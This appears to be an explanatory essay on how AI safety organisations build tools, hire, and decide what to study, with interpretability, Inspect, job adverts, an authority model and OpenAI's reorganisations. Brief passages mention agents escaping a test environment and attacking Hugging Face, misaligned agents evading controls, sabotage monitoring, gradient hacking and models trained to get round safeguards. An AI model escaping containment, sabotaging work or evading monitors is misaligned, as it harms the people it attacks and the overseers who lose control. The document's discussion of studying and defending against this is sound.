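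This costs a lot, because every layer needs connections to itself and to all the layers after it. A 10-layer model needs 55 sets of them and a 20-layer model needs 210, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the size. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, where they trained up to 30 million features. They didn't give the cost of that run, but they estimated what it would take to do the same for two of Google's open models:

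- 2 billion parameters, with 2 million features: about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip
- 9 billion parameters, with 5 million features: about 3,844 hours

One chip would need about nine days for the smaller model and more than five months for the larger. A company can easily afford either, but a student probably can't afford the larger one.

McDougall and colleagues trained such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models and gave them away so that outsiders wouldn't have to pay for the training. They skipped inactive features, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The number of parameters still grew with the square, so they spread the parameters across many devices. But they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For models of up to 27 billion parameters, outsiders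 got simpler tools that treat each layer separately, and one that covers four layers. Anyone who wants to use the full method on the largest model, where the more worrying behaviour is likelier to appear, still has to pay for the training.

The most important restriction came from how Ameisen and colleagues simplified the mathematics. For each prompt, they froze the attention pattern, which determines how a language model moves information between positions in a text. Each feature's input then became a sum of contributions from earlier features, which made the graphs possible. But the graphs couldn't explain why the model attended to particular positions. When the researchers asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph showed that it answered B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. They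 found many cases like this, where the graphs were "essentially useless".

Anthropic's team returned to studying attention with new tools. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a tool for browsing attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Earlier work had traced how one head picks the answer to a multiple-choice question. With HeadVis, the team could see what the same head did across ordinary text, where it seemed to have a more general function of finding whatever the model was about to mention again.

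Another head puzzled the researchers until they used a function that shows a head's behaviour on any sentence the user types. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head linked the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of its own. They hadn't been able to see this from ordinary text. Anthropic left that function out of the version it released, so other groups would have to write it themselves to run similar tests. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

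A second tool from May 2026 doesn't use a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When the team started from unmodified copies, the first one wrote nonsense, so they began by training both on text summaries written by Claude. The descriptions kept the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings, through all the later training.

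The tool was useful in checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions also contain false details, so the team reads them for themes and confirms its findings by other methods.

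### A shared tool: Inspect

Inspect, a free toolkit for testing language models, is a good example of one engineer's design spreading through a field. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire, the founder of the statistics software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical with Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute released it in May 2024. *Case Study* (2024) describes Allaire as a staff engineer who leads its development.

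Other organisations soon came to depend on Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave up its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it.

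A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a way of scoring the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving the model tools, holding a conversation over several turns, and having another model grade the answers. These choices can change the result. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can break into a computer, asking it once, in text, mostly tests what it knows. A model that fails that test may well pass one that gives it a command line and 50 attempts, which tests what it can do. A scorer that looks for an exact phrase may also reject an answer that a grading model would accept.

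Researchers in a hurry tend to use tests that already exist. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests, in areas such as coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. Running one of these takes little work, while studying a risk that nobody has written a test for may take weeks. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but one bad scoring rule can mislead many organisations at once. When each organisation had its own software, two groups that got different answers had a reason to look for the mistake.

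Some tests would be irresponsible without the right engineering. An AI agent that is trying to hack something has to run code, and that code needs to stay inside a sealed environment. The institute's playbook lists this isolation as one of five layers of testing infrastructure, and the isolation was one of the features that attracted Apollo.

Users can replace Inspect's defaults with their own procedures and scorers, added as separate packages. Because this takes programming, a researcher working alone is more likely than an organisation with engineers to keep an unwanted default.

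### What tools leave undecided

Tools make some questions easy to study and others impossible, which gives the people who build them real influence over research. But teams still choose among the questions their tools allow. By the time Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2, it had some of the best software in the world for training sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had nevertheless decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team gave the tools to others and listed topics it hoped they would study, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and hidden goals. Outside groups also choose their own questions. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, reports that the company Goodfire built its own version of Anthropic's tracing method and used it to study how GPT-2, a much older model, handles "greater than".

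According to the 2024 post, Anthropic's interpretability team plans its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time committed the company to reaching certain safety milestones before developing or deploying more capable models. The team's engineers didn't set those milestones. The team builds serious infrastructure only for ideas that have already worked, so someone has to judge which early results count as success before most of the engineering begins.

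Within those limits, engineers can change how a team works without anyone asking them to. During the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Tom Conerly, who built much of the infrastructure, argued for regularly training a standard set of autoencoders as a baseline. He and a colleague wrote the software for it and kept it running. The baseline gave the team a control for new experiments and a way to notice when a change had accidentally made things worse.

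## How employers title, test and hire for the two roles

Whether an engineer can start something like Conerly's baseline depends partly on what the employer hired them to do. Job adverts are the best public record of this, though not a very good one, because recruiters reuse old text and an employer can promise more freedom than a new hire will get. Still, comparing one employer's adverts over several years, or for two jobs on the same team, gives a fair idea of which distinctions the employer still cares about.

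### Google DeepMind

In 2022, DeepMind expected scientists, but not engineers, to lead projects. A scientist generally needed a PhD but didn't strictly have to program well. Many of the alignment team's projects were conceptual, so Shah, who was hiring for the team, could imagine taking someone who reasoned very well about concepts but did badly in the coding interview.

In February 2025, the safety team at Google DeepMind still advertised for scientists and engineers separately. It planned to hire mostly engineers at first, then a more even mix. Engineers didn't need a PhD, and scientists needed either a PhD or comparable research skill. Interviewers might ask applicants for any of the jobs a question such as whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", meaning deliberately influence how the training changed it. The question is too vague to have a correct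 answer, and the interviewers wanted to see how applicants approached it.

The language changed in 2026. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, described the job on the same team as "member of technical staff", the title OpenAI and Anthropic were already using in 2022. Some people on the team lean towards engineering and others towards science, and some roles depend more on engineering skill, but every researcher now has to be a fairly skilled engineer. By April, Google DeepMind had already told applicants in one advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, to more or less ignore the title, because it expected everyone on that team to be strong in both research and engineering.

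Google DeepMind still advertised the two roles separately in 2026, though the adverts are hard to tell apart. The team that monitors AI agents inside Google in case they pursue goals that nobody intended advertised for an engineer in April (*Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*, 2026) and a scientist in June (*Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*, 2026). Both jobs require a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The engineer's job pays $174,000 to $252,000 a year and the scientist's $174,000 to $253,000, before bonus and shares. Either person would work out how misaligned agents could do harm, find ways to detect and prevent it, and build the controls. The scientist would also test the controls by attacking them, and persuade product teams to adopt them.

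The requirements differ mainly in that the engineer needs five years of engineering experience and the scientist two. Oddly, "experience with research" appears only on the engineer's list of desirable extras.

A third advert, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), appeared in the same month as Farquhar and Shah's post. Its first listed duty is to research new alignment methods, and years spent in machine learning research count towards the three years of experience applicants need.

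The company therefore kept both titles but changed what it asked of the people who hold them. Scientists now need to be better engineers than in 2022, and most of these jobs don't require a PhD under either title. The exception is near the top, where Google DeepMind wanted a PhD or equivalent experience, plus publications, for a senior staff research scientist to work on safety training for Gemini, its main AI model.

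Dropping the PhD requirement may not have made the jobs easier to get, because both Loss of Control adverts require experience in a "frontier AI research and development environment", meaning one that works on the most advanced models. That probably rules out more people than a PhD requirement would.

### Anthropic's two ways in

In the strongest public statement of its kind, Anthropic wrote in 2025 on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that large models had "dissolved" the boundary between engineering and research, and that everyone it hired for either had the title of member of technical staff. In the same paragraph, it described its candidates as "strongly bimodal", with one group having mostly engineering experience and the other mostly research experience. Anthropic therefore interviewed the two groups differently and told engineers to apply as engineers, because they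 would do much better that way.

By November 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the page, now titled *Shape how AI meets the world*, and removed the sentences about the boundary and the shared title. It kept the advice to engineers and a promise that they would have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. Anthropic also shortened much of the rest of the page, so the missing sentences are weak evidence that anything changed inside the company.

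The advice is more informative, because if engineers do better in the engineering interviews, the two sets must test different things, and a candidate's background still decides which set they are more likely to pass. This protects engineers from the mistake Jones described, of applying for research jobs and failing on things they are worse at. But interviews sort people by what they have already done, so Anthropic could be right that its staff move freely between research and engineering, even though it hires them through separate interviews.

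Anthropic also reports that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. Some never went to college. These figures cover the whole technical staff, including people who build products. The company doesn't break them down by role, so they don't show whether researchers are more likely than engineers to have a PhD.

Anthropic's adverts still use the old names rather than the shared title. In April 2026, the list on its *Join our team* page included research scientists, research engineers and software engineers. Some adverts combine the roles, such as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which is for people who could describe themselves "as both a scientist and an engineer". Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, a lot of engineering experience and some experience of contributing to AI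 research. A typical project is to train a model to get around the company's own safety techniques and see how well it succeeds.

### What interviews can test

Google DeepMind's safety team asks applicants to write one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. Those who pass have a short screening interview, designed so that practice doesn't help much, then about four remote interviews and a final set to match them with a team. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months. Candidates can use AI coding agents as much as they like in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. The team cares mainly about how productive someone will be with these tools, so a scientist who has good ideas but programs slowly may have an easier time now than in 2022.

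METR relies more on samples of work. According to METR's *Careers*, candidates go through some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial, subject to visa rules and some other restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute must follow civil service rules. *Research Engineer*, an advert for its control team, lists all the selection criteria in advance and requires a criminal record check and security clearance.

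All of these methods are better for finding contributors than leads. An interviewer can watch someone debug a program, but can't watch them choose worthwhile projects over months with little guidance, as a lead must. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves or to a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, neither of which a two-day trial can replace. This may be why employers who want a lead ask for a record of past projects, whatever the job title.

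### Shared titles elsewhere

In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*. It later shortened the title to *Researcher, Alignment*, which doesn't distinguish between the two roles, although the text still describes the role as "Research Engineer / Research Scientist". OpenAI wants a PhD or equivalent research experience, as well as strong engineering skills. The new hire should be able to turn an unclear question about how a model behaves into an experiment, run it and decide what the evidence supports. The job combines work that would be split if some people chose the questions and others ran the experiments.

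OpenAI uses the title "researcher" for quite different jobs. *Researcher, Alignment Training* (2026) is for a senior person who will shape the research agenda for teaching models how to behave. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is for "strong executors" and doesn't require any earlier work on safety. Rogers-Smith would call the senior person a lead and the executors contributors.

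In 2024, METR advertised separately for research scientists, at $158,000 to $365,000 a year, and research engineers, at $180,000 to $420,000. Engineers had the higher range, so METR didn't treat engineering as the lesser job. By April 2025, METR had combined the two roles as "Machine Learning Research Engineer/Scientist", with a senior version. It also created a separate post, "Research Stream Lead", for someone to run a team and take charge of one major area of its research.

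In March 2026, METR put all these roles into a single application, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The advert still distinguishes individual contributors from stream leads. METR wanted contributors for two of its three research streams. For the third, which studies whether a dangerous model would choose to cause harm, it wanted a lead first and contributors later. Contributors need some mixture of scientific judgement, good execution and software engineering, though a narrowly focused researcher might do little engineering. A lead must also be able to set a team's research agenda, hire people and catch mistakes in their work early.

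METR had merged scientists and engineers under one title, within which it still distinguished leads from contributors. It soon brought back more specific labels. By August 2026, it was advertising for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at the same pay as the general role.

Britain's AI Security Institute keeps both titles and puts them on one pay scale. At Level 4, for instance, scientists and engineers both earn £85,000 to £95,000. Their side duties differ slightly in the adverts. Scientists mentor junior researchers and help build a research culture, while engineers share technical expertise and improve engineering practice.

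*Research Scientist*, a job advert from 2025, lists a full pay scale from £65,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. At Level 7, more than half of the pay is an allowance for technical talent, paid on top of the normal civil service salary.

Some of the institute's teams no longer separate the roles. In June 2026, it advertised a joint post on one team (*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*) and an engineer-only post on another (*Research Engineer*). *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* lists the same essential requirements for both titles on the institute's alignment red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Every applicant must have completed at least one substantial research project that involved a lot of engineering. The team hires from junior to principal level under either title, so an engineer can reach principal level without becoming a scientist.

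Titles are therefore a poor guide to how employers divide the work. METR and OpenAI each use one title for jobs with different amounts of responsibility for the agenda, while Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team uses two titles for what looks like almost the same job. The alignment red team comes closest to ending the division, because it asks everyone for the same evidence of both skills. Even there, two people who met the same requirements could have very different amounts of say over what the team studies.

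### Research and production

The big AI companies also separate safety research from production, a split that cuts across the other divisions. MATS learned in its 2025 interviews that these companies fill production jobs largely from inside, with engineers who already know their systems and standards. Outsiders have trouble preparing for this work because they can't study it anywhere else, and because it requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to learn. Someone finishing a fellowship has a better chance of a research job, especially with a specialism such as testing language models.

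All three big companies advertise production or tool-building jobs. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development and three years of testing, maintaining or launching software products. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is a job building internal tools, such as ones for reviewing cases where a model handled a vulnerable user badly. Applicants need at least five years at technology companies but don't need direct experience with AI.

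These adverts don't refute MATS's account, because a company can advertise a job and still fill most such jobs with its own staff, and MATS didn't report what share went to insiders. The requirements fit the rest of the account well, since the companies want people who have shipped products and don't ask for research experience.

Pay also differs between the two roles. On the same day in March 2026, Anthropic posted two jobs on its Safeguards team, which works against misuse. *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) listed a higher pay range than *Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026). METR has a similar gap, even though it sells no products. By June 2026, it had raised the pay range for its general research role, *Member of Technical Staff*. It was also hiring an engineer to run the cloud systems its tests depend on. METR (2026) required eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure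 for that job and treated familiarity with AI safety as a bonus.

| Employer | Research job | Yearly pay | Software or infrastructure job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards | $350,000–500,000 | Software Engineer, Safeguards | $320,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment | $295,000–500,000 | Software Engineer, Safety Engineering | $185,000–385,000 |
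| METR | Member of Technical Staff | $286,000–503,000 | Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer | $286,000–429,000 |

At the top of the ranges, the research job pays $74,000 to $115,000 more. On Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team, the pay gap between scientist and engineer was $1,000. Comparisons between employers mean little because the ranges are wide and depend on seniority, and the companies add shares that METR can't offer. Within each employer, though, whether the job counts as research now seems to affect pay more than whether the person is a scientist or an engineer.

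The newer division, between research and production, separates research engineers from software engineers. The older division still exists within research, where some employers, including METR, expect certain staff to set the agenda and others to carry it out. An engineer can be on the favoured side of one division but not the other.

One of Anthropic's newer teams, Safeguards Labs, combines the two roles. Its job posting, *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, is for engineers who will "define and execute the Labs research agenda". They choose their own projects, test prototypes on past data or a small part of live traffic, and decide when to drop an idea or pass it to a production team. Applicants need a record of leading research projects independently, and the pay goes up to $850,000. The team plans to have about three researchers for every software engineer.

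These engineers are research leads by Rogers-Smith's definition. They also hand prototypes to other engineers to turn into finished software, much like the arrangement Jones thought large models had made unworkable. It can work here because the research engineers build a serious prototype themselves first.

Other teams try to keep research and production together. In 2025, Google DeepMind set up an applied interpretability group and recruited both scientists and engineers to get its techniques into products. Farquhar and Shah expect putting research into practice to become a growing share of the wider safety team's work too. The team prefers to hire excellent people and then find the best work for them, but Google DeepMind concedes in a footnote to the July 2026 post that it has less freedom to do this than it used to because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

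## Who decides what is studied

The ongoing responsibilities of Google DeepMind's safety team limit what both its leads and its engineers can choose to study. Several people each make part of that choice by setting the organisation's aims and budget, setting the team's agenda, picking the next project, or designing each experiment.

For example, a company may hope to catch its AI agents misbehaving by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Executives decide whether to keep that reasoning readable even if this reduces performance somewhat, and how many chips to devote to studying it. A head of safety or a research lead decides that the team will work on monitoring. Usually after hearing proposals, the lead picks a project, such as testing whether a second model can spot sabotage by reading the reasoning. Finally, someone, often an engineer, chooses the tasks, writes the second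 model's instructions and decides how suspicious a passage must be to count as a warning.

Employers rarely publish who makes each decision, so the table below relies on job adverts, interviews and former employees' accounts. In a nonprofit of five people, one person may make all four decisions.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How an engineer can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's aims and budget | Executives and the board, within what funders or investors will pay for | Arguing internally, signing open letters, resigning |
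| The team's agenda | The head of the team or a research lead | Building tools that open up new questions; getting results that make a direction look better or worse |
| The next project | A lead, often from the team's proposals | Proposing projects, estimating their cost, trying an idea quickly |
| The design of an experiment | Whoever builds it, with a lead reviewing the design | Making the decision directly |

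Engineers have less influence over decisions nearer the top of the table. An engineer designing an experiment makes most of the choices alone. Engineers need a lead's agreement to affect the choice of project, but they often know something the lead doesn't, such as that the software for a "three-week" project will take three months. Agendas change more slowly, and an engineer may need a year's results to shift one. Engineers have no special knowledge about the organisation's aims, so they can influence those aims only in the ways any other employee can.

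### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, so the subordinate can end up making the decision without having the right to. The theory covers pairs such as a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student. Applying it to a research lead and an engineer is only an illustration.

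In the model, there are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at first. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick a project at random. The lead investigates and, with probability *E*, learns what every project is worth, but otherwise learns nothing. The engineer learns the same with probability *e*. If the lead knows what the projects are worth, the lead picks the one they like best. If only the engineer knows, the engineer recommends their own favourite, and the lead approves it because they expect it to be better than doing nothing. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The engineer therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

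Learning takes effort, so the engineer has to decide how much to put in. Say that the engineer's favourite project is worth 1 to the engineer and that the effort costs *e*²/2. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost more general, but this version keeps the arithmetic simple. The part of the engineer's expected payoff that depends on effort is then:

(1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2

This is highest when *e* = 1 − *E*. The engineer benefits from investigating only when the lead hasn't already found an answer, so an engineer with an attentive lead investigates less. Now suppose the lead takes on a second team and *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

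| | Attentive lead | Overloaded lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lead learns the options (*E*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the engineer learns them (*e*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lead decides | 80% | 40% |
| Engineer decides | 4% | 36% |
| No project goes ahead | 16% | 24% |

The engineer's share rises ninefold without any change in title or formal rights, because the lead leaves three times as many decisions open and the engineer is three times as likely to know the options.

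Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when the boss has a reputation for staying out of small matters. Bosses investigate more when they have more at stake. If this carries over to research, engineers should have the most real authority over the design of experiments, which involves many small and hurried choices. They should have less over the agenda, because a lead has months to think about it and cares a great deal about it.

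An employer can also hand over the formal authority. In the model, this makes the subordinate investigate harder, because the boss can no longer overrule them, but the boss must then accept choices that may not be the best. A halfway arrangement lets the subordinate start without permission but lets the boss stop the work later, though doing so involves some loss. An engineer who tries an idea for a day and then shows the lead the results is in much the same position.

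### Why shared aims matter

How much a lead loses by leaving decisions to an engineer depends on how similar their aims are. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number, α, between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the lead's best possible payoff that the lead can expect from the engineer's favourite project. If the lead's own favourite is worth 1 to the lead, then, leaving aside the cost of the lead's time, the lead can expect:

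*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

When the lead becomes overloaded, this falls from 0.84 to 0.76 with α = 1, and from 0.81 to 0.47 with α = 0.2. So an engineer who wants what the lead wants can take over more than a third of the decisions with little harm to the research. An engineer who prefers projects that are fun to build, or that would impress a future employer, can do a lot of harm without disobeying anyone.

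This gives a better reason than before for the old 80,000 Hours advice that engineers should care about safety. In the model, the lead also supervises less when α is high, so an engineer whom the lead trusts to care about safety makes more of the decisions.

Trust matters in the other direction too. Engineers often know things that would make a lead's investigation easier, such as which projects are feasible. In the model, an engineer gains by sharing this information only if β, the fraction of their best payoff they can expect from the lead's favourite project, is greater than *e*. For the engineer with the overloaded lead, β must exceed 0.6. People share information for many other reasons, but a lead who keeps overruling engineers on grounds they don't accept may stop hearing about problems.

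In the model, anyone who learns the options learns them perfectly, whereas experienced safety researchers agreed barely more often than chance about which of two proposals was better. It also assumes that the engineer can't change what the lead wants, though persuasion of that kind is probably one of the main ways that junior people influence an agenda. Nobody has measured *E* or *e* on a real safety team. The model helps explain how an engineer could come to decide a lot without formal authority, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

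### Anthropic's promise of equal input

Anthropic tells engineers that they will have "as much input into Anthropic's direction as anyone else". This probably means that they won't have less say than researchers of similar standing, since the sentence comes in a passage that encourages people with engineering backgrounds to apply as engineers. Taken literally, the claim would also cover the chief executive, who has more control over the budget than any junior engineer. Whether engineers do have as much say as similar researchers, and how much that matters, depends on the level of decision.

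Equal input into the company's aims and budget could mean that an engineer and a researcher can both write to the leadership and expect a reply. Both could still have no vote and no real effect on what the leadership decides.

Applied to a team's agenda, the promise would mean that an engineer's case for a new direction is considered as seriously as a scientist's. Engineers define the agenda of Anthropic's Safeguards Labs, which is good evidence that the title doesn't bar someone from setting an agenda at the company. But Anthropic hired those engineers to lead, so their example doesn't show whether engineers hired to carry out other people's projects can set one too.

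The promise is most believable for projects and experiments. Conerly's baseline and the architecture experiments Jones described are examples, though both accounts come from Anthropic's own staff. The engineer who builds an experiment may well have more input into its design than anyone else, which would exceed the promised "as much."

Anthropic supports the promise by saying that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first authors. But an engineer can be the first author on a project somebody else chose. A better test would be a record of who proposed each project, including the proposals the team turned down.

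Anthropic also calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". A shared mission should help, for the same reason that a high α does. But people who agree that AI should go well for everyone can still disagree about whether to release a model or which danger to study first, and someone with formal authority then has to decide.

### Superalignment and the missing compute

Research leads also report to people above them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

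Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to the promised 20%. The team's computing power came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers with a new project could ask for extra between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

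One of Kahn's sources said there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team only a small share for three years without breaking its promise. Kahn's sources all agreed about the shortfall, but they were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to him.

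The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model succeeded in controlling a stronger one. But a source said a lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike had formal authority over the agenda, but executives decided how much of it was possible because they controlled the chips, and they could stop a project without having an opinion about the research.

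The team also depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. Five of them said the shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis, though another said it had been there from the start.

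Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them elsewhere in the company. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. That was a reasonable research strategy, but it didn't address the question OpenAI had created the team to answer.

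In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for AGI safety and alignment, argued against companies making firm commitments because researchers keep changing their minds about what works. Two or three years earlier, many had wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. By the time of the interview, the prevailing view was that this material should be filtered out of training data, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safeguards.

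This is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a much weaker one against promising computing power, which a team can move to a new project whenever its views change. The promise to Superalignment failed because it was vague and nobody could enforce it, not because it tied the team to an outdated plan.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's executives reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

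In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. That team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Nobody seemed to have lost their job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had strong research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

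The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but not about the division of responsibility by subject. Constantin complained that no single team could now see the whole picture, but on OpenAI's account Jain could see it. Even so, the division affects what people study, because each subject lead has good reason to argue for more work on their own risk, and one busy executive has to compare the risks. However, specialists may notice things about their subject that a general team would miss.

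The change looked worse because it came a few weeks after OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. But there are no reports that executives refused these researchers what they needed, as there were with Superalignment. The episode is therefore weak evidence that safety research lost out. It is better evidence that executives decide which lead positions exist, and so who can set a research agenda.

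### A hundred constraints on a product

Shah told Wiblin about a less dramatic limit on what research leads can do. Google could do many things for safety, but only a few at any one time, because it has to produce one set of model weights for Gemini that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and a safety change can unexpectedly upset any of them.

He thought outsiders should picture an AI company as apathetic rather than hostile. In his view, Google DeepMind does care about safety and paid for a safety team when it didn't have to. But everyone is busy, so he thought anyone who wants a change should explain exactly what to do and why it won't conflict with the other requirements.

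Getting an obviously useful change into the product had become harder for Shah's team than working out what to do, which increased its need for software engineers compared with machine learning researchers. This probably also gives those engineers more authority in practice. If a lead has ten good ideas and the company can absorb two, the person who knows which two will work with the rest of Gemini has a large say in which are pursued. The difficulty also makes easier routes more attractive, such as filters outside the model, which are much simpler to update than its weights, although Shah said that they can't solve every problem.

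Engineers in this position mostly choose among other people's ideas. They can stop a proposal by finding that it slows the model, but stopping it doesn't give them a new research agenda. An engineer who cares about safety will also look harder for a way around the slowdown than one who is content to report it.

### Funders

Research leads at nonprofits depend on funders, who told MATS that they prefer a few established directions. A lead who knows this has a reason to choose a familiar topic, or at least to describe an unfamiliar one in familiar terms. This influence occurs before the research begins and leaves little trace, because nobody publishes the results of a project that never got a grant.

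A funder with dozens of grants resembles the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. It can't investigate every choice its grantees make, so a lead who already has funding has a lot of real authority over projects and experiments. The funder's formal authority matters again when the grant runs out. An engineer employed on the grant usually has no contact with the funder, so they have to persuade the lead, who then has to persuade the funder.

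Engineers can sometimes bypass the lead by applying for their own funding. Funders of independent research most wanted Iterators, so an engineer with a well-planned project in an established area may have a better chance than a theorist with a new agenda. The engineer then chooses the project, but within a research direction set by someone else. Some leads at FAR.AI direct grants, so their taste also affects what people who don't work for them choose to study.

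At the big AI companies, investors take the place of funders, and the evidence of their influence is more indirect. Constantin wrote that OpenAI described its reorganisation as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the companies, points out in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that Anthropic pitched investors on building a model ten times more capable. Neither example shows an investor interfering with a safety project. Investors can affect safety research without interfering, because a company that has promised them better products needs chips to build them, and safety teams compete for the same chips.

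### Can staff change a company's aims?

Ellen argues that safety researchers do harm on balance by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Part of the argument is that managers can tell employees to do research they never signed up for, and can fire those who refuse. Long hours among well-paid colleagues also make it harder to think clearly about whether the work is safe. On this view, a junior engineer changes nothing and makes the company look better than it is. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

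80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a job outside safety. Another commenter on Ellen's post argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, the company will hire someone less worried, and the safety-washing will continue almost as effectively. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so people who keep arguing persuasively that AI could kill everyone will shift their colleagues towards that belief.

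The commenter added that engineers who build the models might be more persuasive than safety staff, because colleagues can easily dismiss someone whose whole job is to worry about safety. These engineers may also know more about what the company is developing.

Ellen argued that the decision is more collective than individual. If career advisers stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community would notice, which matters more than who fills one post. She also argued that employees' beliefs alone don't determine how a company behaves, since it hires and fires people as it competes for profit, and those who most want power tend to rise to the top.

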